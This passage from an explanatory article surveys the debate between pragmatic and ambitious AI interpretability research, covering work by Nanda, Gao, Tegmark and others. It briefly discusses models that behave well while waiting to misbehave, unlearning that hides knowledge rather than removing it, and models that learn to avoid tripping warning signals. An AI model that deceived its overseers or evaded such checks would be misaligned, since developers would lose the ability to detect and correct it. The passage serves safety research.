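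Researchers already use the J-lens as one tool among several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used it to help choose individual neurons for safety tasks on open models. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped test methods that some developers use to try to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, a difference that is hard to detect from a model's behaviour.

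### Too slow, or impossible

Nanda and colleagues, who are among the researchers with the best access to models, have stopped trying to explain them completely. They argued that one more researcher would probably achieve more with practical tasks, but they wrote that they could not rule out success with more time and investment, and that they weren't asking anyone to stop. They wanted their own work to pay off within about ten years, and especially within the two to five years in which they thought advanced AI might arrive.

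They also said they would prefer research with quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because long projects without clear milestones tend to go wrong. Nanda had been more pessimistic when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead" because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. This is strong evidence that experienced people did not expect a complete account in time to be useful, but much weaker evidence that no such account exists, because they had tried only some of the possible methods for a few years.

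The two companies' decisions are not independent either. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the essay appeared, Nanda discussed Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 and called it one of the case studies that had influenced him. Companies also release a model every few months, and are likely to value a tool that helps with the next one more than society should. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point about science in general, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The reader added that both would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

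Evidence that the new tools work needs the same caution, because most of it comes from the companies that built them, which choose what to publish about models that outsiders can't examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the audit of Opus 4.6 as a series of case studies, which show that their method can help but not how often it finds nothing or misleads people. They have released their code and trained versions for open models, so other researchers can at least measure how often the method fails on those models.

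### The case for explaining everything

A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and a programmer can build a mistaken picture from many of them. A debugger that shows the program's whole state can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought this would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model that behaves well could be either honest or waiting for a chance to misbehave.

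He also argued that if no one knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning on future models. Developers who understand why it works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

Gao also rejected the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their descriptions, or remove everything outside a supposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. He admitted that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. By the standard he preferred, then, nobody had yet explained anything completely, but he took the scores to mean that the field had plenty of room to measure progress.

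Gao's evidence of progress was a method that trains new models with very few connections, so that their circuits are simple from the start. The 2022 circuit for picking the right name in GPT-2 small used 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 each) and left out the MLP blocks. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often after a day's work. He acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built models that are easy to understand instead of explaining an existing one. He hoped the method would lead to a fully understood model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, and that researchers might then learn from it how to approach GPT-2.

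Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the goal made sense. One argued that no person could hold in mind all the detail of an advanced model, and that answering even a single question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, this reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious. Another thought practical tools could help only up to a point. The more developers rely on a warning signal, the more they encourage models that don't set it off, whereas someone who understands the cause of a problem can fix the cause. On this view, research that seems very limited now could still be worthwhile if it might succeed after ten years, or sooner with a lot of help from AI.

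Full reverse engineering still has many supporters. Besides Gao and Olah, *Reverse engineering* lists Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq among those working on it, and Cammarata believes readable neurons have greatly improved its prospects. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in late 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

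Tegmark proposed that AI systems export what they have learned as formally verified code, which would leave the hardest part to the systems themselves. He compared this to a person who learns a method by practice and then writes it down for others. He also described how symmetrical and geometric structures form inside networks because they help with unfamiliar inputs. This gives some reason to expect that parts of what networks learn can be written compactly.

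A network's exported program could leave out some of what the network does, just as people who write down a skill often leave out things they do without noticing. A proof would show that the program meets its specification, but not that the network follows the program. The plan is therefore safest where the program can replace the network, as it might in a controller for a machine. For a task such as conversation, developers would probably have to keep running the network, and would still need another way to find out what it was doing.
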